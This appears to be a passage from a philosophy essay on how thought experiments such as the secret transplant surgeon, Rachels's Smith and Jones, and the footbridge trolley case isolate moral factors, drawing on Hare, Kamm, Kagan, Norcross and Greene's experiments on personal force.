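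Sidgwick's defenders can reply that these are facts about teaching and justification. They show that it would be wrong to publish the principle, which Sidgwick had already said. Whether they show anything more depends on whether people must be able to explain to one another why an act is right, or whether the right act is just the one with the best results. Utilitarians and their critics disagreed about that before the question of secrecy came up, and the secret killing doesn't give either side a new argument.

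There is also a practical worry, which applies even if nobody ever discovers the killings. Suppose a hundred surgeons become convinced that they can kill one patient, save five and never get caught. Suppose also that each one who is right saves a net four lives, while each one who is wrong kills a patient and saves nobody. If twenty are right, they save a net eighty lives, but the other eighty surgeons kill eighty patients. So if fewer than one in five are right, it would be better if none of them acted. A reader of *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* reasoned similarly about the trolley. He agreed that killing one to save five would be right if we were sure of the facts and set no precedent, but thought a real person was much more likely to have misunderstood the situation than to be in it.

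### What kind of surgeon would do it

Smart noticed that we would probably dislike and fear a sheriff who could bring himself to hang an innocent man, even if hanging him was right. Someone that tough would be dangerous if he were ever tempted to do wrong. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do the right thing in such an extreme case, and to live among people who are the same. This brings back a side effect that secrecy was meant to remove, because people respond to what others are like as well as to what they find out about them.

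*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* develops this into a reply to the secret version of Transplant. Suppose good utilitarian reasoning required surgeons to kill whenever they were sure of getting away with it. Anyone who understood that reasoning could work out that a surgeon who followed it was a danger to his patients, even if he had never killed anybody. People would then avoid him just as they would after a scandal. So he should ask what would happen if everyone at least as clever as he is could deduce what he would do in this situation, and by that test he shouldn't kill.

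The post bases this on timeless decision theory. According to this theory, you should choose as if you were deciding what your way of reasoning will recommend wherever anyone uses or predicts it. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the particular act matter, and the post concedes that by that standard the surgeon should go ahead.

One of the post's readers described something similar in real life. A gay social worker whose clients are gay men sometimes sees a friend leave a club with a client who he knows has HIV. He says nothing, because if people believed that professionals broke confidentiality even to save lives, they wouldn't come for testing. Even if he could send his friend a warning that nobody would ever trace, clients who could tell he was the sort of person to do that would have the same reason to stay away.

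Most of us would rather be operated on by a surgeon who believes in our right not to be killed than by one who only worries that killing us would scare people away from hospitals. The second surgeon would lose their reason not to kill us if they concluded, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out. A surgeon who wants to do as much good as possible therefore has a reason to become the kind of person who wouldn't consider killing a patient. Adams (1976) makes the general point in *Motive Utilitarianism*, drawing on Sidgwick's view that we are more likely to achieve happiness if we limit how far we consciously aim at it.

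Even a small effect on each patient could matter. Say a surgeon sees 10,000 patients in his career and gets one perfectly safe opportunity to kill one and save five. If something about his character makes one patient in a thousand avoid treatment, and half of those patients die, that is five deaths, more than the net four lives he saves by killing.

All this depends on how well patients can read the surgeon. Most people have no idea what theory of decision their surgeon follows, and a surgeon who would kill in secret can also pretend to be horrified by the thought. If he pretends well enough, he loses no patients over his willingness to kill. The post answers that no human being could be confident of knowing so much more than everybody else. That is reasonable as advice to a real surgeon, but an author can stipulate it, just as McCloskey stipulated that the sheriff had first-rate evidence.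 The post admits in a footnote that it is open to this kind of objection. Its author has no idea what to think about a world in which patients really didn't mind knowing that doctors might kill them to save more lives.

Another difficulty is that a person with the best character may not always do the best act. Suppose it is best for surgeons to be incapable of killing a patient. Such a surgeon will let five people die even in the one case where killing would have no side effects. An act utilitarian has to say that he did the wrong thing from the best motives. Someone who accepts timeless decision theory would deny this, because on that view the surgeon can't separate this one choice from what people can predict about him. The dispute is whether we should judge an act by what it causes or by the whole policy it belongs to. Even if we should judge it by the policy, the only reason to spare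 the young man is that killing him would make other people afraid.

### Fighting the hypothetical

People often call it "fighting the hypothetical" when someone rejects a detail of the case instead of answering the question. *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* illustrates the problem with an example from criminal law. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob had thrown salt over his shoulder and sincerely believed this would protect everyone in the building. Under the American Model Penal Code, Bob killed Charlie knowingly only if he was aware that his act was practically certain to kill. Bob lacked that awareness, so he did not kill Charlie knowingly. A student who replies that no jury would believe Bob is probably right about juries, but hasn't shown that he understands the definition of "knowingly".

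The post originally asked people not to change the subject at all. Its author later clarified that they should notice when they are doing so and justify it. That seems a better rule, because there are often good reasons to change the subject. One reader complained that many hypotheticals are traps. Somebody asks whether you would use a gun if it were the only way to kill Hitler, then treats your answer as a concession about gun laws. Another reader suggested asking the real question directly. In the Monty Hall problem, asking whether switching improves your chance of winning the car rules out answers about preferring goats. If Yudkowsky's puzzle had asked whether enough tiny harms can outweigh a terrible one, prase and the poster might have finished their discussion much sooner.

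In *Thought Experiments in the Law*, the law professor R. George Wright (2023) goes further. He accepts that students and barristers should answer hypotheticals from teachers and judges. Everywhere else, he thinks people should first resist a thought experiment on as many points as seem appropriate, and look for insights in it only later. He objects that a short story leaves out circumstances that a good decision would have to take into account and, like Crain, that readers fill the gaps without noticing. We also never find out what would have followed from our answer, as we do with real decisions.

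His longest example is a famous story that the legal scholar Lon Fuller published in 1949. A landslide traps five cave explorers, and ten rescuers die during the thirty-two days it takes to free them. A doctor tells the five by radio that they could probably survive by eating one of the group, but no official or priest will advise them on whether to draw lots. On the twenty-third day they throw dice and kill the man who is picked, although he had withdrawn his consent before the throw. A court sentences the four survivors to hang under a law that allows no other penalty for wilful killing.

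Wright asks why nobody managed in twenty-three days to drill a hole and pass food through it, and why officials who presumably knew the law didn't warn the men about it. These are good questions about how to run a rescue service, but they don't help answer Fuller's question of how judges should apply a harsh law to four men already on trial.

Wright's other, more interesting objection starts from David Hume's idea that rules of justice make sense only where people aren't desperately short of everything they need. Wright thinks the explorers were so short of food, and so cut off from society, that no court had jurisdiction over what they did. He can accept every detail of Fuller's story and still dispute that such a case can teach us anything about a working legal system, so Fuller couldn't answer him by adding another detail.

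The same distinction applies to the surgeon case. Replying "but people would find out" contradicts the story, whereas someone who says that a verdict on a perfectly secret killing can't guide a hospital, where nothing is perfectly secret, accepts the story and limits what follows from it. The second reply is usually better, but it can be abused. Dan Kervick, commenting on John Q's post, observed that moral theorists tend to stop trusting imagined cases suspiciously close to the point where the cases start to count against their own theories. A utilitarian who dismisses the secret surgeon case as too unrealistic should be just as ready to dismiss unrealistic cases that support utilitarianism.

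### Adding an effect or adding an option

Quiggin's own objection to the surgeon's case was a version of the proposal to use one of the five as the donor. The patients would agree to draw lots, and the surgeon would kill the loser. Five people would survive, including the man who came for tests, which is as many as if the surgeon had killed him. Nobody would violate anyone's rights, and the surgeon would have one fewer transplant to perform. Quiggin concluded that killing the healthy man is a worse plan.

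An act utilitarian compares each act with the alternatives, so a new option can make the killing wrong just as a new side effect can. But the panic counts against the killing even when the surgeon has no alternative. If the killing is wrong only because drawing lots would have been better, it becomes right again when drawing lots is impossible.

Saving four of the patients by drawing lots to sacrifice the fifth would often be impossible. One reader pointed out that the healthy man's tissue can match all five patients without their matching one another. Thomson's version adds another obstacle, because two of her patients need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. If a kidney patient loses the draw, he has no good kidney to give the other kidney patient, who also dies. The same is true of the lung patients. Only the heart patient can save the other four, so a draw would usually fail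 unless it were rigged to pick him.

The version Quiggin quotes also states that there is no other way to save any of the five. He calls an assumption that rules out his lottery ad hoc, but this assumption was in the story before he proposed the lottery. It is also easy to grant, because supposing that the surgeon has no other option doesn't change what it would mean to kill the young man. It is harder to imagine that no nurse would mention the killing, no relative would investigate it and no patient would ever fear it.

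## Changing one factor while holding the rest equal

An author can keep side effects out of a verdict by describing two cases with the same side effects and asking whether one is worse. If two killings are equally secret, the fear of discovery can't explain why people condemn one more than the other. The author then doesn't have to stipulate that there are no side effects, and equal side effects are easier to imagine than a killing that affects nobody except the victim.

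### Smith and Jones

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked a policy that the American Medical Association had adopted in 1973. The policy condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels thought many people accept this distinction because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting die. He tested that belief with the two men who want their cousins dead.

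Smith and Jones each stand to inherit a lot of money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones creeps in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and the boy drowns without his help. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
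2. Neither man behaved better than the other.
3. If the difference between killing and letting die mattered in itself, one of them would have behaved better.
4. So the difference doesn't matter in itself.

To support the second step, Rachels imagined Jones pleading that he had only let the boy die. Nobody would accept this as even a partial excuse. Rachels then applied the conclusion to medicine, arguing that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

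Rachels thought most actual killings are worse than letting die, because murderers tend to act from greed and doctors from kindness. The consequences can also differ, since someone dying of throat cancer may suffer longer if the doctor merely stops treatment. In a later chapter, also called *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, he added that a family might want a comatose relative allowed to die but not killed, which is a reason to let the patient die. On his view, all such reasons concern the pain or the family's wishes, and they would count just as much if they favoured killing. So pointing out that lethal injections might frighten other patients doesn't refute him.

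The later chapter also makes the side effects of the two cases more alike. In its version of each, nobody finds out and the man gets his inheritance.

### Removing confounders

Rachels compared his method to experiments that children do at school. A candle under a bell jar goes out when it has used up the oxygen, while a similar candle outside keeps burning. Since only the air supply differs, that must be why one candle goes out.

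In *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* (2021), Katherine Furman develops the comparison with a headache drug trial. Age, weight, smoking and sleep all affect how fast people recover. If the patients who take the drug also sleep more, researchers can't tell whether the drug or the sleep cured them. Sleep is then a confounder, a factor that interferes with the relationship the researchers are studying. In a thought experiment, a confounder is anything that distracts a reader's intuition from the principle under test. If Jones had frozen in shock, we would blame him less than Smith because of the shock, so our reaction wouldn't show how letting someone die compares morally with killing.

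Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, says that trolley cases look artificial because philosophers construct them "like scientific experiments". They need cases where one theory permits an act that another forbids. When readers condemn pushing the large man off the footbridge, they may just dislike shoving somebody by hand. Kamm therefore imagines a device that topples him at the press of a button. She still finds this wrong, so she concludes that physical contact wasn't the reason pushing him seemed wrong.

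### Are the two cases really alike?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill points out that Smith and Jones don't have the same options. Jones could kill the boy or let him die, but Smith can't merely let him die, because the boy isn't in danger until Smith arrives. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and holds him under instead of just watching. Hill thinks this man acts worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

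But a man who goes out of his way to hold a drowning child under seems crueller than one who waits, so this comparison may also have a confounder. We could stipulate that the third man holds the boy under only because he thinks the boy might otherwise recover. Jones was ready to do the same, though, so it becomes harder to see why the third man is worse.

Kamm disputes the verdict that Smith and Jones are equally bad. She says it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the boy back to life. If she is right, the two men differ in a way that we miss if we ask only who behaved worse.

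Kamm also raises a deeper problem with equalising two cases. When we let someone die, he loses only life that he would have had with our help. Victims of killing usually lose life that they would have had without us, but there are exceptions. Suppose you can disconnect yourself from Thomson's violinist only by doing something that kills him. He loses only the time that your kidneys would have given him, and killing him may be no worse than letting him die. So an author who makes a killing match a letting die in this respect too may have removed what usually makes killing worse. Kamm instead takes a feature that belongs to letting die, adds it to a case of killing, and checks whether the killing becomes less bad. If it does, and no feature of killing has the same effect on a case of letting die, she counts this as evidence that the two differ in themselves.

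Alastair Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, replies that this would show only that the feature matters. Even if a pint of Guinness a day is better for you than any other amount, as his grandfather held, it would be silly to tell someone who drinks a glass a day that a pint is better in itself than a glass, just because a glass doesn't always hold a pint. Only the amount matters. Kamm could accept this and still think most killings are worse, since most murder victims don't need their murderer's help to stay alive. Norcross doubts that the feature matters at all, and says he has found nobody who shares some of the judgements her argument depends on.

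### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that Rachels's conclusion doesn't follow even if the cases match perfectly and Smith and Jones are equally bad. The third step of Rachels's argument assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every matched pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan traces this to an Additive Assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its individual factors. On this assumption, if killing adds ten units of badness, it adds ten in a bathroom, a hospital or a war, so one pair of cases is enough to detect it.

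The trouble is that a different pair can give the opposite result. Kamm imagines a trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn onto another track where there are also five. If he turns it, he kills five people, and if he doesn't, he lets five die. It seems clear that he must not turn it. Rachels's reasoning, applied to this pair, would prove that killing is worse in itself than letting die, and applied to Smith and Jones it proves the reverse. Either one of the pairs is flawed or the reasoning is. (An act utilitarian could say the first, on the grounds that turning the trolley is no worse than leaving it, or that a person who kills five strangers for no benefit would alarm everyone else.)

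Kagan also asked why we should add factors rather than, say, multiply them. Philippa Foot's view of euthanasia illustrates the point. As Kubota describes it in *Positive and Negative Euthanasia (II)*, a patient's right to life normally forbids anyone to kill him, but he can waive the right if he wants to die. Suppose the right not to be killed has a strength of 10 and any right to be kept alive has a strength of 2. We multiply each strength by 1 if the patient still holds that right and by 0 if he has waived it.

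| Patient | Objection to letting him die | Objection to killing him | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to live | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 8 |
| Has asked to die | 2 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

A philosopher who considered only patients who had asked to die would find no difference and might conclude that killing is never worse, which would be a serious mistake about patients who had not asked to die. If the factors simply added up, the last column would have the same number in both rows.

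Experiments can go wrong in the same way. Furman describes a scientist who wants to know whether matches cause fires and strikes them in a vacuum to exclude every confounder. Nothing burns, so the scientist concludes that matches have nothing to do with fire. The vacuum lacks oxygen, which Furman calls a support factor, something a cause needs to have its effect. A patient's wish to live may likewise be a moral support factor, without which killing is no worse than letting die.

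But multiplication doesn't explain Smith and Jones. A multiplier has little effect when the badness it multiplies is at or near zero, and what both men did was terrible. Suppose killing makes an act a quarter worse. If Jones's conduct scores 100, Smith's should score 125, and the gap should be easier to see than in a milder case. If both score 100, killing multiplies badness by 1, so it makes no difference in any other case either. To avoid Rachels's conclusion, we need a more complicated account, in which something about these particular cases cancels the difference.

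Norcross insists that anyone who takes this line must say what that something is. Critics often object that Smith and Jones act from malice, whereas doctors act from kindness. But every matched pair holds countless things fixed. Both boys die in bathrooms, and nobody thinks the conclusion therefore applies only to deaths in bathrooms. Even if malice is worse than kindness, that gives us no reason to think the difference between killing and letting die matters only when people are kind.

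Warren Quinn, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, offers the kind of explanation Norcross demands. Quinn thinks killing takes more to justify than letting die. That doesn't mean an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die, because blame depends much more on motive and expected harm. His example is that police need less justification than your neighbours to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by officers is at least as bad as one by a neighbour.

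Smith and Jones have no justification for what they do, so comparing them, like comparing two unjustified break-ins, can't show how much justification each kind of act needs. For that we need cases where something counts in favor of the act, such as saving five people. I find this the most convincing reply to Rachels because it explains the result of his comparison without making malice a special exception.

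### Roles, promises and public rules

Quinn's example of the police officers also helps clarify the argument about institutions. A police officer's role changes how much weight a reason has. The role may also have other consequences, such as making people trust or fear the police, but these are separate from its effect on the reason's weight.

On Foot's view, as Kubota reports it, everybody has a duty not to kill you, but you have a right to be saved only by certain people, such as doctors, bodyguards and firefighters. Suppose a firefighter and a passer-by would face the same risk by entering a burning house, both decide not to, and the person inside dies. The firefighter has violated that person's right to be saved, while the passer-by may have been uncharitable but hasn't violated a right. The fire and the death are the same, so we can see a difference without imagining the public losing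 confidence in the fire brigade.

A promise can work similarly. Wanting to sleep late is a good reason to stay in bed on a Saturday, but not if you have promised to drive a friend to hospital at seven, even though you are just as tired. In the same way, the rules of punishment do not allow Rawls's judge to treat deterrence as a reason to convict an innocent man.

Let every life count as 1, and let Z be the number of lives lost because people stop trusting hospitals. If the surgeon's job matters only through its consequences, the total value of killing the young man is 5 − 1 − Z. If we stipulate that the killing stays secret, Z is zero and the total is 4, so he should operate. But if his job means that the lives he could save don't count as a reason for killing his own patient, the total is (0 × 5) − 1, or −1, even with secrecy. Having fifty patients to save instead of five wouldn't change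 it. If their lives counted at a tenth of the usual weight, the total would be −0.5 with five patients and 4 with fifty, so the killing would become right if enough people needed organs.

Someone might complain that the story ignores the fact that the man is a surgeon. If she is worried about what will happen to the hospital, stipulating that no one finds out answers her complaint. But it doesn't if she thinks surgeons aren't entitled to weigh their patients' lives this way, because he is still a surgeon even when no one finds out.

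This second kind of claim is easy to abuse. Someone with no side effects left to cite can always say that the context changes how much everything counts, and no stipulation about consequences will refute him. He needs to give the explanation that Norcross asks for. In the surgeon's case, he might say that nobody could sensibly agree to be put to sleep by someone who was free to compare the value of their life with that of their organs. But the surgeon's role can't be the whole explanation, because people also condemn pushing a stranger off the footbridge.

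### Beauchamp's reply to Rachels

The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp answered Rachels by considering rules instead of single acts. As Kubota sets out the argument, our present rules forbid doctors to kill patients but sometimes let them allow patients to die. People who feel that an injection is worse than withdrawing treatment, even when the injection would cause less pain, are judging the injection by these rules. To justify changing the rules, Rachels would have to show that different ones would do more good over the long term.

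Allowing some killing would spare some patients a painful death. But the ban on killing is connected to other rules that express the idea that we must not harm people, including those that protect people with dementia, disabled newborns and people with mental illness. In this argument, the rules are like threads in a cloth, where pulling out a central one loosens the rest. If doctors could kill some patients, people might gradually come to value life less and fear for themselves.

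Beauchamp and Rachels could both be right. Even if killing isn't worse in itself than letting die, a rule against it might have better effects than a rule allowing it, and Rachels had already said that consequences can make a moral difference. They disagree more directly about whether doctors should write the distinction into official statements of medical ethics. Rachels wanted them to stop doing so, and Beauchamp's argument gives them a reason to continue.

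The strength of this reason depends on whether the other rules would weaken. Anyone who expects them to should also explain why letting patients die hasn't already weakened them, since it too involves deciding that a life need not continue. Kubota objects that a patient begging to die won't care about vague benefits to unknown people in the distant future. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that those people's interests don't matter.

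When legislators choose between the rules, they weigh the effect on vulnerable people along with the other consequences. Once they have chosen, the rule changes what other facts can justify. A dying patient's pain is a reason for his doctor to give him morphine or stop treatment, but under a ban on killing it doesn't entitle her to give him a lethal injection. In a Boston Review essay, Kamm leaves aside slippery slopes and rules for doctors, and argues from cases that euthanasia is sometimes permissible. A supporter of Beauchamp's rule could agree with her about those cases and still vote for the ban.

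### Using more than one pair

To test whether one factor changes the effect of another, we need at least four cases. For example, we can compare killing with letting die in one setting, compare them again in another, and check whether the difference between them is the same. Kamm's verdicts on the trolley problem already form such a set.

| Who acts | Turns the trolley towards one person | Topples one person into its path |
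|---|---|---|
| Driver | Permissible | Wrong |
| Bystander | Permissible | Wrong |

In this table, the verdict depends only on the method, not on who acts. However, Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley, because he may not make a stranger bear a harm that he would refuse to bear himself. If we change that one verdict to "wrong", it matters who turns the trolley but not who topples the man, so the two factors seem to interact.

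A verdict of "permissible" or "wrong" may be too coarse to show whether moral factors simply add up. Suppose being the driver earns an act 3 points, turning the trolley earns another 3, and an act is permissible if it has at least 5. The driver who turns the trolley gets 6 points, the driver who topples the man and the bystander who turns the trolley get 3 each, and the bystander who topples the man gets none. Only the first act is permissible, so being the driver changes the verdict on turning the trolley but not on toppling the man, even though it adds 3 points in both cases. It is therefore better to ask how wrong each act is. This may not help with Smith and Jones, whose behaviour is so bad that readers may give both the worst possible score and miss a small difference.

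Readers' answers can also vary for reasons they themselves think irrelevant. Norcross tested one of Peter Unger's cases on several classes. A trolley is about to kill six people, and you can stop it by sending a large man on motorised roller skates into its path by remote control, which kills him. When this was the only alternative to doing nothing, 65% to 75% of the students in all but one class said you must do nothing. Other students also had two middle options, one that would kill three people and one that would kill two. Of these students, 75% to 85% said that sending the skater was permissible. Yet all the students agreed that the middle options made no moral difference.

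The order of the cases also affects people's answers. More than 95% of Norcross's students approve of turning the trolley when he asks about it first, but a much smaller majority approve when he asks about the transplant first. So it is safest to put each case to different people, and then ask whether they think the feature that changed their answers should have changed them.

With ten features that might matter, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and nobody will test them all. Furman argues in the journal *Ergo* that real cases can help us notice features we would have left out. Kamm's method of inventing many variations can't guarantee that we notice them, because it depends on what the philosopher happens to think of. Thomson's violinist, for instance, is a stranger plugged into your circulation. Furman cites Elselijn Kingma's work on how a real foetus implants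 in the wall of the womb, where the mother's tissue completely covers it in the early stages. This suggests another case to try, in which the violinist's body has partly grown into yours, though biology can't settle whether the difference matters morally.

Furman accepts that any description of a real case also leaves things out, but says that we can at least check it against what happened. Real cases also bring back the confounders, so they are better for finding a neglected factor than for measuring it.

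A single matched pair can still disprove a general claim. If Smith and Jones are equally bad, then killing doesn't always make an act worse. If the bystander must not turn the trolley from five people to five others, then killing is sometimes harder to justify than letting die. But neither pair can show that the difference never matters, or that it always matters by the same amount.

Rachels wanted to draw a conclusion about doctors, so he would have done better to compare two doctors. In a better example, two patients ask to die, and their doctors want only to help them. One doctor gives an injection and the other switches off a respirator, and both patients die painlessly at the same hour. Readers who see no moral difference between these acts agree with Rachels about these patients, whatever they think of Smith and Jones. If they do see a difference, they can change the patients' wishes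 or the hospital's rules to find out whether it remains.

We could also test the objection about trust with four cases. Either a surgeon kills a patient who came for a check-up, or a stranger with no medical role kills a passer-by, and each killing is either secret or public. In every case, the killing saves five people. If the two acts are equally bad in secret, but publicity makes the surgeon's much worse and the stranger's only slightly worse, that would support the view that being a surgeon matters because of what the public will do. If the surgeon's act is still worse in secret, his role or his relationship with the patient must matter in some other way.

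## Whether people's judgements follow the stipulations

Comparing a surgeon's secret killing with a stranger's secret killing is useful only if readers imagine both as secret. A reader can accept the stipulation that "nobody will ever find out" and still react as if somebody might. He is then judging a different case from the one described, and may not notice.

### Reactions learned in ordinary life

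Some utilitarians think this happens whenever a case is strange enough. In *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, Sprigge (1965) held that McCloskey's examples of useful but unjust punishments are often fanciful and lose much of their force for that reason. Sprigge defended unmodified act utilitarianism and thought it absurd to retreat to rule utilitarianism. He wasn't trying to make utilitarianism agree with ordinary feeling.

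If a principle claims to cover every possible act, even a fanciful example can refute it, so it isn't obvious why such examples should be weak. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare offered a reason that starts from how people come to have moral reactions.

Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia turns up, in Oxford for one afternoon and hoping to see the colleges. He may decide that he ought to break the promise, and still feel a twinge when he does. In a more serious case, he is smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, and the guards ask what is in the trunk. He is certain that he ought to lie, but feels guilty when he does. Hare was glad that people react like this, and thought that someone who didn't would be a morally worse person. So people can still feel that an act is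 wrong when they are convinced, for good reasons, that it is right.

He explained this by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level we follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying, which our upbringing has attached to strong feelings. The principles must be simple enough to learn and to apply to situations that are never quite alike. They must also be firm, because people under pressure "cook" their calculations and easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does more good than harm. At the critical level we choose these principles and settle conflicts between them by asking what would be best for everyone affected. Hare described two extremes, and the rest of us are a bit of both. The archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses, would need only critical thinking, while the prole, who is incapable of it, would have to take all his principles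 from other people.

Hare thought that when we choose principles for everyday use, we should ignore most of the odd cases that novelists and philosophers invent. He compared the choice to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, for instance because a car catches fire and the belt stops an unconscious driver from being thrown clear. It is still rational to wear one. The size of the effects also matters, but on these figures a belt would be a bad idea only if the average harm in the 5% were more than nineteen times the average benefit in the 95%.

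The same reasoning applies to the sheriff. According to Hare, our intuitions are sound because they give acceptable results in common cases, so well-brought-up people will naturally recoil from the utilitarian verdict in an uncommon one. They would recoil whether or not the verdict was correct. If 95% of them would be appalled either way, learning that they are appalled gives us no reason to change our minds about whether the framing is right.

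Hare found support in a story by Bernard Williams, in which someone can save nineteen innocent people by shooting one. Everybody has qualms about shooting the one, but even Williams seemed to consider that it might be right. If so, people can feel the greatest repugnance at an act and still conclude that they should do it.

This also helps answer an older complaint about side effects. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, observes that if a utilitarian condemns killing only for its effects on other people, he seems to leave out the person killed. Hare can answer that good training makes us react directly to the victim. Someone brought up not to kill the innocent doesn't first consider how much a killing would frighten the neighbours. Those fears may help explain why parents should teach the principle, even if people who have learned it never think about them.

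The weak point in Hare's argument is that we can't tell whether a case lies outside the range of our intuitions until we know which of its features matter, and the two sides disagree about that. The sheriff's case is unusual because nobody will ever find out, but it also has an ordinary feature, which is that an official kills a man he knows to be innocent. If our reaction responds to that feature, and that feature is also what makes the act wrong, then the reaction is working properly. The case of the alien who asks the way to the library is far stranger than the sheriff's, yet few people doubt their judgement that we shouldn't eat the alien.

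### Juba and Camaica

Hare tried his theory on a harder example in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). *Slaves and Citizens* describes the two neighbouring islands he invented for it. In Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and never uses cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica are free but so poor that they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Hare agreed that in such conditions it would be right not to abolish slavery. But he thought the conditions unlikely, because real masters wouldn't go on treating slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt their moral sense until any advantage disappeared.

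When critics offer slavery as a counterexample, utilitarians often reply that actual slavery has always caused more suffering than some available alternative. *Utilitarianism and Justice*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this reply can't save the theory, because a counterexample doesn't have to be real.

Hare accepted the implication about Juba, but questioned whether our reaction to it is reliable. On his view, as *Utilitarianism and Justice* explains, people ought to loathe slavery because of its real-world effects. We can't stop loathing it when a philosopher describes a kinder version, so we feel that slavery in Juba is wrong too. If utilitarianism is true, this feeling is mistaken about Juba but still reflects well on us.

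One could try to test this by asking readers what they object to. A reader who says that the masters would start beating their slaves has brought in something the story excludes. Another who says that nobody should own a person, however kindly, seems to have taken the story as Hare wrote it. But Hare could reply that she is just putting a well-taught abhorrence into words. Her answer shows that she understood the case, but it doesn't show where her reaction came from.

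The lecture notes raise a better objection. Hare can explain an intuition away as a response to ordinary conditions only if the case is extraordinary, and framing an innocent man need not be very extraordinary. Prosecutors may sometimes face this choice, when a conviction would calm a city and nobody would learn the truth. If such cases arise in the conditions under which people formed their intuitions, Hare can't dismiss the intuition by saying that it was formed for different conditions.

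A utilitarian might say that we are really judging the prosecutor's character, much as Smart expected us to dislike the sheriff. The notes observe that this still implies the prosecutor did the right thing. They suggest judging acts by the character traits they display, and judging only the traits by their usefulness. On that theory, the prosecutor acted wrongly. A critic will ask why the best character wouldn't include a willingness to frame people in perfectly safe cases. The answer is that this willingness may be unstable in human beings, and likely to decay into a willingness to frame people whenever it is convenient.

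People often confuse two arguments against far-fetched cases. The first is that moral principles exist to guide people in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply about Juba. An act utilitarian can't easily make this argument, because he claims to know what makes any act right. Hare didn't make it. The second is that Juba is relevant but we can't trust our reactions to it, which is partly a claim about psychology.

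### Moral short-cuts

Psychologists call a mental short-cut that usually works but sometimes misleads a "heuristic". In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many then rated it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People had judged how well Linda's description fits a feminist instead of how probable each statement was. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer but still felt as if a little man in his head were jumping up and down and shouting the wrong one.

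"Never kill a patient" might be a short-cut of this kind. It gives the right answer in almost every hospital, and killing the patient still seems wrong when someone describes a case in which the usual reasons against it are missing.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Anyone can prove the mistake about Linda by counting bank tellers, and people accept the proof even if the feeling remains. No similar count can prove that the judgement about the surgeon is mistaken. A utilitarian who says that the young man's right not to be killed is just a rough guide to well-being has assumed that well-being is what matters. An opponent can reply that counting lives is the rough guide, which gives the right answer when a lifeboat crew must choose which group to row towards, but the wrong one when saving the larger group means cutting somebody up.

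### Do people believe the trolley will stop?

It is easier to investigate whether people accept the facts of a story than whether their reactions to it are sound. In the footbridge case, readers may doubt that a man's body can stop a trolley, even if the author says it will. One person dies if the push works, and six die if it fails. If the probability of success is p, pushing saves a net 5p − 1 lives on average, which is 4 when p is 1, 1.5 when p is 0.5, and negative when p is below 0.2. A failed switch causes no extra deaths, because the trolley never reaches the man on the other track. So someone who approves of the switch and condemns the push could be a consistent utilitarian who doubts that the push would work.

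Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested for what they called unconscious realism, in which people replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without being aware of it. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them three dollars each. They told participants that the stories might not be realistic and asked them to suspend disbelief. They excluded the 31 people, out of 664, who said they couldn't or wouldn't.

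In the main story, a bystander called Joe stands on a footbridge behind a railway workman with a heavy backpack. Pushing the workman off will stop the trolley and save five others. Joe is too light to stop it himself, and there is no time to take off the backpack. Each reader saw one of four versions:

| How Joe makes the workman fall | Readers |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 |
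| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 160 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch some way off | 82 |

Readers rated the act's moral acceptability on a nine-point scale. They then estimated the chances that the results in real life would be as described, worse, or better.

People who thought the results would be worse gave lower ratings, as unconscious realism predicts. But after the researchers adjusted for these expectations, in effect comparing readers of different versions who expected similar results, readers still judged pushing with a pole less acceptable than opening a trapdoor from beside the workman. A gap that large would arise by chance only about six times in a thousand. The gap was 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen reader of the trapdoor version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the pole version about 61% of the time. Neither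 Joe's distance from the workman nor his use of a pole rather than his hands made a detectable difference. The ratings depended instead on personal force, meaning whether the force that moved the victim came from Joe's own muscles.

A smaller online study of 91 people gave a similar result. In its scenario, a speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers only if it gets rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back.

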